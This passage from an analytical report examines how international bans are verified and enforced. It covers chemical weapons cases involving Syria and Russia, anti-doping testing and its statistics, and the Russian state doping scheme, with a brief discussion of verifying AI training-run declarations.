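Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, explain that the severity of this problem depends on how easily an inspector can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how closely the technology is tied to the rest of the economy. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, so satellites can observe them without anyone entering a sensitive site. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the building around it may contain valuable commercial secrets. According to Wasil and colleagues, concern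 about such secrets was one reason the United States rejected a proposal for verifying the biological weapons ban.

Chemical weapons fall between these cases. Ordinary industry uses their precursors, but a sample can show whether a plant has made sarin without revealing the rest of its work. A chemical plant's secrets are also mostly commercial, so governments risk less by opening a plant to inspectors than by opening a military base. This may help explain why governments accept routine industry inspections but are wary of starting a round of challenge inspections that could reach their own bases. They also have other reasons for reluctance, such as protecting intelligence sources.

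Daley applies the same argument to an agreement under which countries would declare large AI training runs. A cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programmes at once. By checking a training run, a monitor could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national security work. Daley wants monitoring systems to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected party check what the systems collected. Testing a chemical sample only for listed substances achieves much of this. Researchers have reduced information leaks in six narrow AI verification tasks, but Daley considers it unproven that such methods would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

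## When a state breaks the chemical weapons ban

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, handed over part of its chemical weapons and went on using the rest. Under Article XII, members can ask an offender to correct the violation, suspend its rights in the OPCW, recommend joint measures such as sanctions, and refer grave cases to the United Nations. But only the UN Security Council can make sanctions binding on every country, and Russia, then Syria's ally, has a veto. Many governments also accuse Russia of using banned chemicals.

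### Disarmament under threat of force

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to more than 1,400. UN inspectors confirmed that sarin was used but had no mandate to name the attacker. The United States blamed the government of Bashar al-Assad and threatened air strikes. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead, and Syria joined the Convention on 14 September.

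Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, a third more than outsiders had assumed, according to The Trench's *Syria's CW declaration*. The OPCW and the United Nations ran a joint mission to remove them during the civil war. Uzumcu (2024), who led the OPCW at the time, recalls that more than thirty countries and the European Union paid into its trust fund. Ships carried the last declared chemicals out of Syria in June 2014, and several countries destroyed them, some of them on an American ship.

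The threat worked because Assad had reason to expect an attack and Russia preferred disarmament to American intervention. Such a threat was hard to repeat. In September 2013 the Security Council resolved to impose measures if Syria failed to comply, but imposing them required a new vote, which Russia could veto.

### What Syria kept

Syrian government helicopters were dropping chlorine on rebel-held towns by 2014. In April 2017 an aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun and killed more than 80 people, although Syria had supposedly given up all its sarin. Assad's government denied every attack, and Russia suggested that rebels had staged them.

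Inspectors had doubted Syria's declaration from the start. They raised 26 issues with it, many about nerve agents or munitions that Syria might have hidden, and had resolved only seven by 2026. Syria had declared 26 locations linked to chemical weapons, but OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists more than 100 others that may have been involved. Member states could have demanded challenge inspections of such sites but never did.

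Western governments twice used force instead. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack. In April 2018 it struck again, with Britain and France, a week after a chlorine attack killed 43 people in the town of Douma. The Security Council authorised neither operation. Two former inspectors later disputed the OPCW's conclusions about Douma, but its investigators reaffirmed the use of chlorine in 2023 and held the Syrian air force responsible.

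### Attribution after the Russian vetoes

Until 2015 the OPCW could establish that an attack had taken place, but not who was responsible. The Security Council then created a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the OPCW and the UN, to identify those responsible. OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) recounts that the mechanism attributed several attacks to Syrian forces and others to the jihadist group Islamic State. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions based on its findings. When the mechanism's mandate came up for renewal that autumn, Russia said its methods were flawed and repeatedly vetoed the renewal. The investigation ended in November with several important cases unexamined.

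Its supporters then turned to the OPCW's conference of members, where no state has a veto. Sixty-five states, a third of the membership, requested a special session. In June 2018 the conference voted by 82 to 24 to have the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Such decisions need two thirds of the votes cast for or against. With 82 votes in favour, opponents would have needed 42 votes to block the decision, whereas Russia could have blocked it alone in the Security Council.

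The OPCW set up an Investigation and Identification Team, which published its first findings in April 2020. The team examined three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had used sarin in two of them and chlorine in the third, which hit a hospital. That standard is lower than a criminal court would require but higher than general suspicion. Investigators had bomb fragments, witness statements and flight records, and could compare traces of the sarin with the chemicals Syria had surrendered in 2014.

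*The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, by Fadel Abdulghany, who heads a Syrian human rights group, describes what followed. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and sites behind the Ltamenah attacks, disclose its remaining stock and correct its original declaration. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the conference voted by 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Executive Council and hold office. No member had received such a penalty before, according to Newsday.

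Syria remained a member, so it could still attend meetings and had to accept inspections. Expelling it would have been worse for the other members, because it would have ended Syria's obligation to accept inspections. The suspension therefore reduced the Assad government's influence in an organisation whose investigators it was already obstructing. The findings probably mattered more as a basis for sanctions by individual governments and as evidence for future trials.

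### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government opened sites and archives to inspectors. By June 2026 it had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. But Israeli attacks disrupted some of the work, and 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before inspectors could account for them.

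At a Security Council meeting recorded in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), an American diplomat said the munitions included empty bombs of the type used at Khan Shaykhun and empty rockets similar to those fired at Ghouta. They support the earlier findings against Assad's government, which had denied keeping any chemical weapons, but they do not prove who carried out a particular attack. Russia's delegate had warned in June against assigning blame too quickly, and said the OPCW had compromised itself long ago.

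In June 2026 Syria added another production facility, two storage sites and a chemical used to make nerve agents to its declaration. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first they had witnessed since 2014. They are still searching, and in early November they identified what they believe to be equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report by Syria's state news agency. Later that month the government announced the destruction of a first chemical missile, according to *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026), from the same agency.

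The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights on 9 July 2026, when 19 of the 26 issues were still open. The 2021 terms required Syria to meet all the demands first, but the conference decided in November 2025 to let the Executive Council take progress into account. Insisting on the original terms would have punished a cooperative government for its predecessor's concealment. Restoring the rights leaves the OPCW with less to withhold if cooperation stalls, though it can suspend them again.

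### Novichok and the accusations against Russia

In March 2018 someone put a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, on the door handle of Sergei Skripal's house in Salisbury, England. Skripal was a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. He and his daughter survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died in July after handling a perfume bottle that contained the poison. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, but the organisation did not say who had used it. Britain charged three men it identified as Russian military intelligence officers, and a public inquiry concluded in 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the attack. Russia denies any involvement, and two of the suspects said on television that they had gone to Salisbury to see the cathedral.

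The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight in August 2020. Laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden found a Novichok agent in his samples, and the OPCW confirmed the result. Russia said its own doctors had found no poison.

Governments responded individually or in groups. Britain began expelling Russian diplomats ten days after the Salisbury attack. More than twenty other countries joined in, and together they expelled about 150. The United States restricted some lending to the Russian state, and the European Union created a sanctions list for people involved with chemical weapons. These measures did not prevent the attack on Navalny two years later, although Russia might have carried out more attacks without them.

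The accusations in Ukraine mostly concern tear gas. The Convention lets police use it against riots but bans it as a method of warfare. In battle, it can drive soldiers out of trenches and into gunfire. The United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. OPCW laboratories found CS, a common tear gas, in samples from an attack near the village of Illinka in September 2024, so the evidence for tear gas is stronger than for chloropicrin.

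The 2018 decision does not allow the OPCW to investigate who carried out the attack near Illinka. The OPCW's director-general told members in 2025 that they would never have accepted a general power to identify attackers in 2018, and that they must decide on other countries case by case. The OPCW may, however, help a state with its own investigation. In November 2026 it published a 79-page Ukrainian report that blames Russian troops. *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) describes a CS grenade dropped from a drone and reports that Ukrainian prosecutors have named a Russian commander as a suspect in a related series of attacks.

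*Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the OPCW considered Ukraine's handling of the evidence up to its standards. That supports the chain of custody and the chemical analysis, but the finding against Russia is Ukraine's own. Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, said the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. Russia also accuses Ukraine of using chloropicrin twice in 2026, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti's *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия* (Алешин, 2026). Thirty-four countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop using tear gas, according to Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia* (2026).

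Russia has also lost the Executive Council seat it had held since the OPCW began work in 1997. It failed to win re-election in 2023 and has lost every year since. In November 2026 it received 46 votes and lost to Poland and Estonia, according to the Ukrainian agency UNN's *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО* (2026). Tarabrin complained that states with shared military interests would now hold more than a third of the seats. Members may have voted against Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine rather than its use of chemicals. Unlike Syria after 2021, Russia can still vote in the full conference and stand for the council again.

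### What the penalties cost

| Act | Main response | Delay | Cost to the accused state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarin in Ghouta, 2013 | American threat of air strikes | 24 days until Syria joined | Its declared stockpile |
| Sarin in Khan Shaykhun, 2017 | American missile strike | 3 days | Damage to one airbase |
| Sarin and chlorine in Ltamenah, 2017 | Suspension of Syria's rights in the OPCW | 4 years | Votes and offices for 5 years |
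| Novichok in Salisbury, 2018 | Expulsions and sanctions | 10 days until the first expulsions | About 150 diplomatic posts and some access to credit |
| Tear gas near Illinka, 2024 | Ukrainian finding with OPCW help | 26 months | Condemnation so far |

The governments that responded quickly relied on their own intelligence and did not wait for an international finding. The OPCW took three years to attribute the Ltamenah attacks and another year to suspend Syria, but its process gave many more states a reason to act, including those that did not trust American or British intelligence.

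The 2017 missile strike was severe and came within days, yet Syrian forces used chlorine in Douma a year later. Better attribution raises p in the deterrence condition, but even certain discovery does not deter a government that has more to gain than to lose from an attack. Assad was fighting for survival, so a vote in The Hague mattered little by comparison.

Officially attributing the attacks to Syria still mattered when the Security Council could not act. There had been a dispute about whether rebels had staged the attacks, and the official finding gave other OPCW members a basis for suspending Syria without Russian consent. Investigators have also preserved their evidence for prosecutors, and Syria's new government told the Security Council in September 2026 that it was preparing a first trial. The OPCW could not arrest anyone, impose economic sanctions or force its way into a hidden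 store.

### Whether the norm survived

The ban may have held because even its violators respected it in public. Syria and Russia denied the accusations and blamed their enemies rather than claim a right to use chemical weapons, and in 2019 Russia joined the consensus to add Novichok agents to the Convention's list of the most dangerous chemicals. Many of the attacks involved chlorine or tear gas, which have legal uses and are easier to explain away than sarin. If the need for secrecy leads violators to use fewer or weaker weapons, the ban protects people even when nobody punishes the violators. But Assad may have hidden the stockpile for fear of another American strike, and the need to deny them did not prevent the sarin attacks of 2017.

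The other reading is that enforcement stops when a great power is the violator or protects the violator. The vetoes, the weak suspension and the lack of an OPCW finding on who used tear gas in Ukraine all support this. But in 2013 Russia helped disarm its ally Syria when the alternative was an American attack. A protector can therefore make enforcement possible if it has something to lose by refusing.

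The second reading fits the penalties better. Syria surrendered its declared chemicals when it faced an attack, but inspectors found much of what it had hidden only after the government fell. The first reading may explain why other states did not follow Syria's example, although most of them had little military use for such weapons. Russia is harder to coerce, because a credible threat of force against a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous and Russia can veto binding UN sanctions. Other governments can expel its diplomats, restrict its finances and vote it off committees, but so far these measures have not made it admit a violation.

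## Testing athletes: detection, stored samples and bans

Sports bodies can exclude doping offenders but have difficulty finding them. A doping ban in one sport applies in every sport that has accepted the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) code.

### Strict liability

WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) holds athletes strictly liable for any banned substance in their bodies, whether or not they meant to take it. Each sample is divided between two bottles, A and B, which are sealed in front of the athlete. If a laboratory finds a banned substance in A and confirms it in B, that is enough to prove a violation. Intent and carelessness affect only the length of the ban.

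Anti-doping bodies can rarely prove what an athlete intended, and under strict liability they don't have to, whereas chemical weapons inspectors must judge what a factory's chemicals are for. Athletes who test positive because of a contaminated supplement or piece of meat therefore still lose their result, and they must show that they were not at fault to avoid or shorten a ban. According to WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide*, contamination is a legitimate problem, but many athletes who did dope also use it as an excuse.

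### Unannounced tests and the biological passport

Steroids help athletes mainly during training, and an athlete can stop taking them before a race. Testers therefore need to test athletes without notice between competitions. World Aquatics, the international swimming federation, reports that 4,073 of the 5,345 samples collected under its 2025 programme were taken outside competition.

Leading athletes must tell testers where they will be, including one hour every day when they will be at a stated place. Three missed tests or filing errors within twelve months count as a violation. An athlete who has just doped can therefore hide from the tester twice in a year without a ban. A third failure usually brings a two-year ban, which panels can cut to one year unless the athlete's last-minute changes of plan suggest that they were avoiding tests.

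Testers use the biological passport to look for the effects of doping rather than the drug itself. They take blood samples over months or years, and a statistical model predicts the range in which an athlete's next values should fall. Suppose a cyclist's haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, has always been between 14 and 15 grams per decilitre, and about 1 per cent of the cyclist's red cells have been young. A new sample shows 16.5 grams and 0.4 per cent. A blood transfusion would explain both changes, since the added blood raises haemoglobin and the body responds by making fewer new red cells. Altitude and illness can also shift these values, so experts review the profile before anyone brings a case.

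The effects of a transfusion can outlast direct traces of it, which gives testers more time. But an athlete who takes small, steady doses may never leave their predicted range. After professional cycling introduced passports in 2008, extreme values became rarer in riders' blood tests. This could mean that riders doped less or that they doped more carefully.

### Bans, informants and appeals

| Violation | Usual ban under the 2027 Code |
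|---|---|
| Steroids and other drugs that athletes seldom take for innocent reasons | 4 years |
| Drugs that athletes more often take for other reasons | 2 years, or 4 if the testers prove intent |
| Three whereabouts failures | 2 years, with a minimum of 1 |
| Evading a test or tampering with one | 4 years |
| Supplying drugs or giving them to an athlete | 4 years to life |
| Third violation | Life, with some exceptions |

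Athletes also lose the results they got while doping and the prize money that went with them. Salaries and sponsors' payments are harder to recover.

An athlete who exposes other offenders can have up to three quarters of a ban suspended, and in exceptional cases WADA can agree to no ban at all. This reduces one offender's penalty to make it more likely that others are caught. If a coach supplies drugs to ten athletes and one of them informs on the rest, that athlete's ban may fall from four years to one. The sport gives up three years of that ban but could ban the other nine athletes for a combined 36 years.

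Athletes can appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Lausanne, in some cases after a national appeal. WADA can also appeal if it thinks a federation or national agency has been too lenient. In 2018 the Chinese swimmer Sun Yang's entourage smashed a container holding a blood sample, and the swimming federation's panel gave him only a warning. WADA appealed, and CAS banned him for eight years. Switzerland's highest court set the ruling aside over an arbitrator's apparent bias, and a second panel reduced the ban to four years and three months. If an organisation fails to decide a case by a reasonable deadline, WADA can go to CAS as though the organisation had cleared the athlete.

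### Changes from January 2027

The new World Anti-Doping Code takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sport Integrity Australia, the country's anti-doping agency. Several changes make it more lenient toward athletes who did not mean to cheat. The existing leniency for contaminated products will extend to other sources, such as intimate contact with someone who has taken a banned drug. An athlete who cannot find the source of a positive test may still have a four-year ban halved by presenting reliable scientific evidence that the result does not fit intentional doping. *The 2027 World Anti-Doping Code*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes a fixed two-month ban for athletes who had good medical grounds for using a drug but never obtained permission.

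Other changes are meant to produce more confessions and information. A prompt admission will take 25 per cent off any ban of up to four years. Previously, it took a year off four-year bans only. Informants will no longer have to wait for their information to lead to disciplinary or criminal action, as long as it uncovers a violation. An athlete who explains how to beat the tests, but has nobody to name, can have up to 15 per cent of a ban suspended. That is about seven months of a four-year ban, which may not be enough to persuade many athletes to reveal a method that works.

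### How many athletes dope, and how many test positive

Laboratories analysed 288,865 samples in 2023 and reported banned substances in 0.80 per cent of them, up from 0.77 per cent the year before, according to Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*. The number of samples rose by 3.2 per cent in 2024, according to Athletics Illustrated's *India is the most doped country for third consecutive year*. Rates differ widely between countries. India's anti-doping agency had 260 positives among 7,113 samples in 2024, or 3.7 per cent, according to Dawn's *WADA names India worst doping offender for third straight year* (2025). India's higher rate may reflect more doping, better-aimed testing or both.

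The share of positive samples understates the share of athletes caught, because many athletes give several samples. The International Weightlifting Federation (IWF, 2026) collected 3,068 samples from 1,150 lifters in 2025 and confirmed 24 violations. That is 0.8 per cent of the samples but 2.1 per cent of the lifters.

Neither figure measures how many athletes dope. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) estimated this by questioning 2,167 athletes at the 2011 World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, and the 2011 Pan-Arab Games in Doha. Each athlete thought of a person whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell in the first ten days of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question about whether the person was born between January and June. Otherwise, the athlete answered whether they had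 knowingly doped in the past year. Only the athlete knew which question they had answered.

The researchers could still work out the overall doping rate. Among 1,000 athletes, about 330 should get the birthday question, and about half of them, 165, should answer yes. If 457 athletes answer yes altogether, the other 292 must come from the 670 who got the doping question, so the rate is 43.6 per cent.

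The estimate of doping prevalence in Daegu had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 39.4 to 47.9 per cent. The estimate for Doha was 57.1 per cent, with an interval of 52.4 to 61.8 per cent. Official tests were positive in 0.5 per cent of cases in Daegu and 3.6 per cent in Doha, according to *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*, a review of blood doping.

*Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022), which shares an author with the survey, later questioned these estimates and published results from a second method used at the same events. Athletes saw five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. This method put doping at 21.2 per cent for Daegu (interval 9.7 to 32.7) and 10.6 per cent for Doha (1.8 to 19.4). The analysis also suggested that almost a third of the athletes in Daegu had not followed the instructions. Most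 comparable surveys of elite athletes put doping between 0 and 25 per cent.

Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, replied that the second method fails a simple check, because it put the use of vitamins and other supplements in Doha at 8.6 per cent when other research finds about 70 per cent. Athletes had to keep the count in their heads and may have lost track. When the researchers allow for this, the same answers imply doping rates of at least 37 and 40 per cent. The researchers stand by the first survey, with lower limits of 30 per cent for Daegu and 45 per cent for Doha, but do not claim that the figures describe sport today.

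Careless answers are unlikely to explain the high estimates. An athlete who presses a button at random says yes half the time, which pulls the result towards 50 per cent. If 30 per cent of the athletes in Daegu had done this, the true rate would still be about 41 per cent. Nearly four in five would have had to answer at random to turn a true rate of 21 per cent into an estimate of 43.6 per cent. The same would have happened if about one in five had pressed "yes" regardless of the question, but athletes have little reason to do that.

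If the lower estimate is right and 21.2 per cent of the athletes in Daegu had doped in the past year, the tests there caught about one in 42 of them. If the higher estimate of 43.6 per cent is right, the tests caught about one in 87. Tests at the event could not have caught every doper, because a test in August may find no trace of a drug taken in January.

### Why repeated tests miss dopers

If each test has a 5 per cent chance of catching a doper, the doper has a 95 per cent chance of passing one test and a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) of passing ten. Ten tests therefore catch 40 per cent of dopers, and forty catch 87 per cent.

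Few athletes face forty tests in a short time. The ITA (2026), an independent agency that runs testing for many federations, collected 41,770 samples from 17,300 athletes in 2025, about 2.4 each. An athlete who gives three samples a year would need more than 13 years to reach forty. Other agencies may test the same athletes, and top athletes face more tests than average.

The 5 per cent figure depends on timing. Suppose an athlete takes a drug once every 30 days and it remains detectable for three days. A random test then has a 10 per cent chance of falling within those three days, and if the laboratory identifies the drug in half of those cases, the overall chance of detection is 5 per cent. With a smaller dose that is detectable for only twelve hours, the overall chance drops to 0.8 per cent. Advance warning also lowers the chance, because an athlete who hears about half the tests in time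 to avoid a positive result can be caught only by the other half.

| | Caught after 10 tests | Caught after 40 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Three-day window, no warning | 40% | 87% |
| Three-day window, warning of half the tests | 23% | 64% |
| Twelve-hour window, no warning | 8% | 28% |
| Twelve-hour window, warning of half the tests | 4% | 15% |

The calculation also assumes that each test is an independent chance to catch the doper. If laboratories do not know that a drug exists, forty tests are no more likely to find it than one. In the early 2000s several American athletes used THG, a steroid designed to escape detection. Laboratories could not find it until 2003, when a coach anonymously sent the authorities a used syringe.

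Imperfect tests can still change behaviour. The women's world records in shot put and discus, set in 1987 and 1988, stood for more than 35 years. Athletics expanded unannounced testing soon afterwards, and results in the throwing events fell. But the East German and Soviet sports systems, which had produced many of the best throwers, collapsed at about the same time. A more recent survey, *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing*, found no more doping in sports that the American anti-doping agency rates as high-risk than in others. Heavier testing in those sports may have offset the greater temptation, or the risk ratings may be inaccurate.

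### Stored samples

Laboratories can freeze a sample and test it again when methods improve. Since 2015 the Code has given anti-doping bodies ten years to bring a case, up from eight, and they can keep samples for that long. They keep only selected samples. Sport Ireland, the Irish agency, put 108 into long-term storage in 2024.

Athletes lost more than 70 medals, 31 of them from the London Games, after retests of samples from the 2008 Beijing and 2012 London Olympics. Many of the retests were positive for old steroids because laboratories had learned to look for breakdown products that stay in the body much longer than those they had originally tested for.

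An athlete who dopes and expects to be retested has to evade both today's tests and those developed over the next ten years, without knowing what the new tests will detect. This should worry a young champion whose income depends on a reputation. It matters less to someone who plans to retire in two years, because a ban cannot hurt a retired athlete and the sponsors will already have paid. An athlete who gives a penalty 10 per cent less weight for each year of delay will treat one that comes eight years later as less than half as severe as an immediate one. Retesting also cannot detect drugs that had left the body before the tester took the sample.

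### The inspection game

Testing costs money, so organisers would rather not test clean athletes, and athletes would rather not dope when a test is coming. Economists call this an inspection game. In the illustration below, the organiser's payoff comes first, and a test always catches a doper.

| | Athlete stays clean | Athlete dopes |
|---|---|---|
| **Organiser tests** | −1, 0 | −1, −40 |
| **Organiser does not test** | 0, 0 | −20, 10 |

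If the organiser always tested, nobody would dope and the tests would be wasted, but if it never tested, everybody would dope. The only stable outcome is for the organiser and the athletes both to be unpredictable. An athlete who dopes gains 10 if not tested and loses 40 if tested. When the organiser tests 20 per cent of the time, the expected gain (0.8 × 10) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 40), so the athlete has no reason to prefer doping or staying clean. A test costs the organiser 1 and saves it 20 if the athlete has doped. When athletes dope 5 per cent of the time, the average saving (0.05 × 20) equals the cost, so the organiser has no reason to prefer testing or not testing.

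Harsher bans here save the organiser money but don't reduce doping if the organiser is free to cut back on testing. If a doper who is caught loses 90 instead of 40, the organiser needs to test only 10 per cent of the time, and athletes still dope 5 per cent of the time. A harsher ban does deter doping if an outside body fixes the number of tests.

In the same game, more athletes dope when the organiser fears scandal. Suppose the organiser loses 15 from bad publicity and departing sponsors when it catches a doper. Testing is then worthwhile only if at least 20 per cent of athletes dope, so doping rises from 5 to 20 per cent. If a scandal harms the organiser as much as hidden doping does, the organiser stops testing and every athlete dopes.

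One remedy is to take testing away from anyone a scandal would hurt. Weightlifting and swimming have handed their programmes to the ITA. The 2027 Code bars national anti-doping agencies from delegating tests or cases to a national sports federation, and bars anyone involved in running such a federation from working on an agency's operations.

Another is to make it harder for an agency to drop a positive test quietly. In 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for a banned heart drug. China's agency accepted that a hotel kitchen had been contaminated and closed the cases without penalties. The public learned of them only in 2024. WADA explains that under the new Code, an agency that wants to drop such a case must first notify the athlete, impose any mandatory suspension and ask an independent expert for an opinion. The agency can reject the expert's advice, but if it loses on appeal, it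 must pay the other side's costs and may face penalties.

### The Enhanced Games

The Enhanced Games, a commercial competition that allows banned drugs, lets athletes compete outside the anti-doping system. The first edition took place in Las Vegas in May 2026. Folsom (2026) reports in *Enhanced Games Announces Swimming Events and Prize Money Format* that every competitor was to earn money. Pelshaw (2026) recounts in *ESPN's E60 Documentary Examines The Enhanced Games And The Impact Of PEDs* that several competitors had trained in Abu Dhabi while taking performance-enhancing drugs.

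Federations had tried to deter athletes from leaving for events such as the Enhanced Games. In June 2025 World Aquatics adopted a rule that bars anyone who competes in or supports such an event from its own competitions and posts. The organisers of the Enhanced Games sued World Aquatics, WADA and USA Swimming for $800 million, alleging an illegal restraint on competition, and an American judge dismissed the case that November. Like the ozone treaty's ban on trade with non-parties, the rule penalises dealing with outsiders, whether or not the athlete has doped. It can therefore apply to swimmers such as the American Hunter Armstrong, who says he raced clean in Las Vegas.

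The threat of a ban works as long as official competitions are worth more to athletes than alternatives such as the Enhanced Games. Hunter Armstrong says that eight members of the American national team, including Olympic champions, have asked how to enter the next Enhanced Games (Stewart, 2026, *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games*). But asking doesn't commit them to compete, and Armstrong has an interest in the event's success. Blacker (2026), in *The Enhanced Games Never Truly Had A Soul*, dismissed the event as hollow and not really about sport.

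An athlete might also hope to retire, take drugs for a season of prize money and then come back. Athletes who return from retirement already have to be available for testing during a waiting period. The 2027 Code adds that it does not stop a federation from refusing membership to someone who doped while retired, even though the rules did not bind the athlete then.

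## Russian state-sponsored doping and the punishing of a powerful institution

Drug tests catch dopers only if laboratories report what they find. From 2011 to 2015 the Moscow laboratory, the only one in Russia that WADA had accredited, concealed positive results on orders from the sports ministry. Testing athletes more often or banning them for longer would not have helped, because the people responsible for catching dopers were protecting them. Sports bodies had to punish an institution instead, and they disagreed for years about how.

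### How the scheme worked

In May 2016 WADA asked Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, to investigate. *The independent person report* (McLaren, 2016) found that the ministry had directed the scheme with help from the FSB, Russia's security service. The Court of Arbitration for Sport later set out the steps in *WADA v. RUSADA* (2020).

Laboratory staff first screened each sample. If it looked positive, an intermediary used the bottle number to get the athlete's name from the Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA) and passed it to a deputy sports minister. The deputy minister replied with "quarantine", which let the case go ahead, or "save". For a saved athlete, the laboratory stopped the analysis, reported a negative result to WADA and changed its own records to match. It still reported some positives, so its results did not look suspiciously clean.

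This method would have been too risky at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, because foreign experts worked in the laboratory. Instead, at night, staff passed sample bottles through a hole in the wall to a neighbouring room. The FSB had worked out how to open the supposedly tamper-proof caps. Its officers and the laboratory's staff replaced the urine with clean urine that the athletes had supplied months earlier, and returned the bottles before morning.

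President Putin dismissed these findings as "based on the testimony of one man", according to WFDD, an American radio station. That December, McLaren (2016) added physical evidence in *The Independent Person 2nd Report*. Investigators had found scratches inside bottle caps, salt levels that no human body produces, and male DNA in samples from two female ice hockey players. McLaren concluded that more than 1,000 athletes in over 30 summer, winter and Paralympic sports had benefited from the concealment. The evidence against many individual athletes was much weaker than the evidence for the scheme.

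### Whistleblowers and journalists

Informants exposed the scheme that drug testing had missed. Vitaly Stepanov, who worked for RUSADA, approached WADA in 2010, but WADA had no power to investigate until its 2015 Code took effect. Stepanov and his wife Yuliya Stepanova, an 800-metre runner, gave secret recordings to a German broadcaster, which showed a documentary in December 2014. A WADA commission confirmed widespread cheating eleven months later. Grigory Rodchenkov, the "one man" in Putin's remark, had directed the Moscow laboratory before fleeing to the United States. The *New York Times* published his account in May 2016.

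The chance of being caught (p in the deterrence condition) had come to depend almost entirely on insiders, and sports bodies did little to encourage more of them to come forward. The athletics federation cleared Stepanova to run as a neutral at the 2016 Olympics in Rio, but the International Olympic Committee (IOC) refused to admit her because she had once served a doping ban.

### Three different answers in 2016

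On 18 November 2015 WADA declared RUSADA non-compliant with the Code and suspended the laboratory's accreditation. Britain's agency, UKAD, took over part of the testing of Russian athletes. But the declaration did not exclude anyone from competition, because the organisers of each sport decided how to respond to an agency's non-compliance.

The athletics federation had suspended its Russian member a few days earlier and kept the suspension in place for Rio, with an exception for one long jumper who trained in Florida. The International Paralympic Committee excluded the entire Russian team. WADA urged the IOC to do the same, but twelve days before the opening ceremony the IOC left the choice to the 28 federations that run the summer sports. More than two thirds of the 389 athletes Russia had selected were able to compete.

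The IOC acted more firmly after its own inquiry. In December 2017 it suspended the Russian Olympic Committee, fined it $15 million and barred sports ministry officials from the 2018 Winter Games in Pyeongchang. But 168 Russians competed there as "Olympic Athletes from Russia", and the IOC lifted the suspension three days after the Games ended.

### Reinstatement first, evidence later

WADA's conditions for reinstating RUSADA required Russia, among other things, to publicly accept McLaren's findings and to give investigators access to the samples and data stored at the Moscow laboratory. Russia replied that the samples were evidence in its own criminal investigation and could not leave the building. By May 2018 Russia had made no progress on either condition.

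WADA then softened its terms. On 20 September 2018 it reinstated RUSADA in return for a promise that Russia would deliver the data by 31 December and allow retests of suspicious samples by the following June. WADA thus gave up its main means of pressure before it had the evidence. Donors to the ozone treaty had been more careful with Russia's CFC makers, and paid them only once they had confirmation that the factories had closed.

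Russia missed the December deadline. In January 2019 WADA's experts copied more than 23 terabytes of data in Moscow. They could check it against an older copy of the laboratory's database, which a whistleblower had given WADA in 2017. Records of suspicious results had disappeared from the new version. Someone had also backdated files, removed entries from user activity logs, and planted messages that made Rodchenkov look like an extortionist. WADA's compliance committee concluded that the changes were deliberate and that some took place while the experts were copying the data. RUSADA denied that anyone had manipulated the data.

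On 9 December 2019 WADA imposed a four-year penalty. It punished the failure to hand over authentic data, and not the doping scheme itself.

### The court halves the penalty

RUSADA disputed the decision, which sent the case to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. On 17 December 2020 the arbitrators found unanimously that RUSADA had broken the rules, but they reduced the consequences.

| | WADA's decision, 2019 | Court's award, 2020 |
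|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 years | 2 years |
| Athletes | Neutral status for those who could show they had no part in the scheme | Neutral status for anyone not serving a ban |
| Government officials | Barred from major events | Barred, unless the host country's leader invited them |
| Leaders of the Russian Olympic Committee | Barred from major events | Free to attend |
| Hosting the Olympics or world championships | Barred | Barred |

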